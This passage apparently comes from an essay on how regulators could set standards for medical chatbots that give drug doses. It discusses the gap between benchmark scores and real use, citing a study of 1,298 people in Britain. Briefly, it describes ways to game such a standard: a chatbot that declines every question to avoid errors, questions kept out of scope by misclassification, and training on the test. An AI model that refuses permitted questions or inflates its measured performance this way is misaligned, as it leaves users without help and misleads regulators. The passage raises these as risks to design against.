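A company could most easily pass by having its chatbot decline every question, so the standard also needs to set a minimum share of questions answered. Setting that minimum for each group of drugs would prevent a company from answering every question about paracetamol while declining those about lithium, where the margin between a useful and a toxic dose is narrow. A company might also keep questions outside the limit by not classifying them as dosing questions, so regulators would have to check a sample of real conversations while protecting users' privacy. Tricks that can make a published error rate look better, such as training on the test, would work here too.

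A maximum error rate also gives a company no reason to improve once it has met it. Regulators could lower the maximum as the best models improve, and courts could still hold a company liable for errors it could have prevented cheaply.

The gap between a test and real use is a harder problem than cheating. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. The chatbots, which are now old, named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full description. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than those who used any other sources they liked. Florida cites the study as evidence that AI misdiagnoses people, but much of the failure came from the conversation, in which users left out important details or did not act on a correct suggestion among several.

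The same could happen with doses. A chatbot may know the maximum dose of ibuprofen for a healthy adult and still endanger a user who does not mention having kidney disease. A test whose questions include every relevant detail would not reveal this. A better test would have ordinary people use the chatbot to solve realistic problems, and count it as wrong if they ended up with a dangerous dose. This would cost more than an automatic test, but far less than the patient trials that regulators expect before a company sells a new drug. The chatbot could pass more easily if it asked about age, weight, kidney disease and other medicines before giving a dose.
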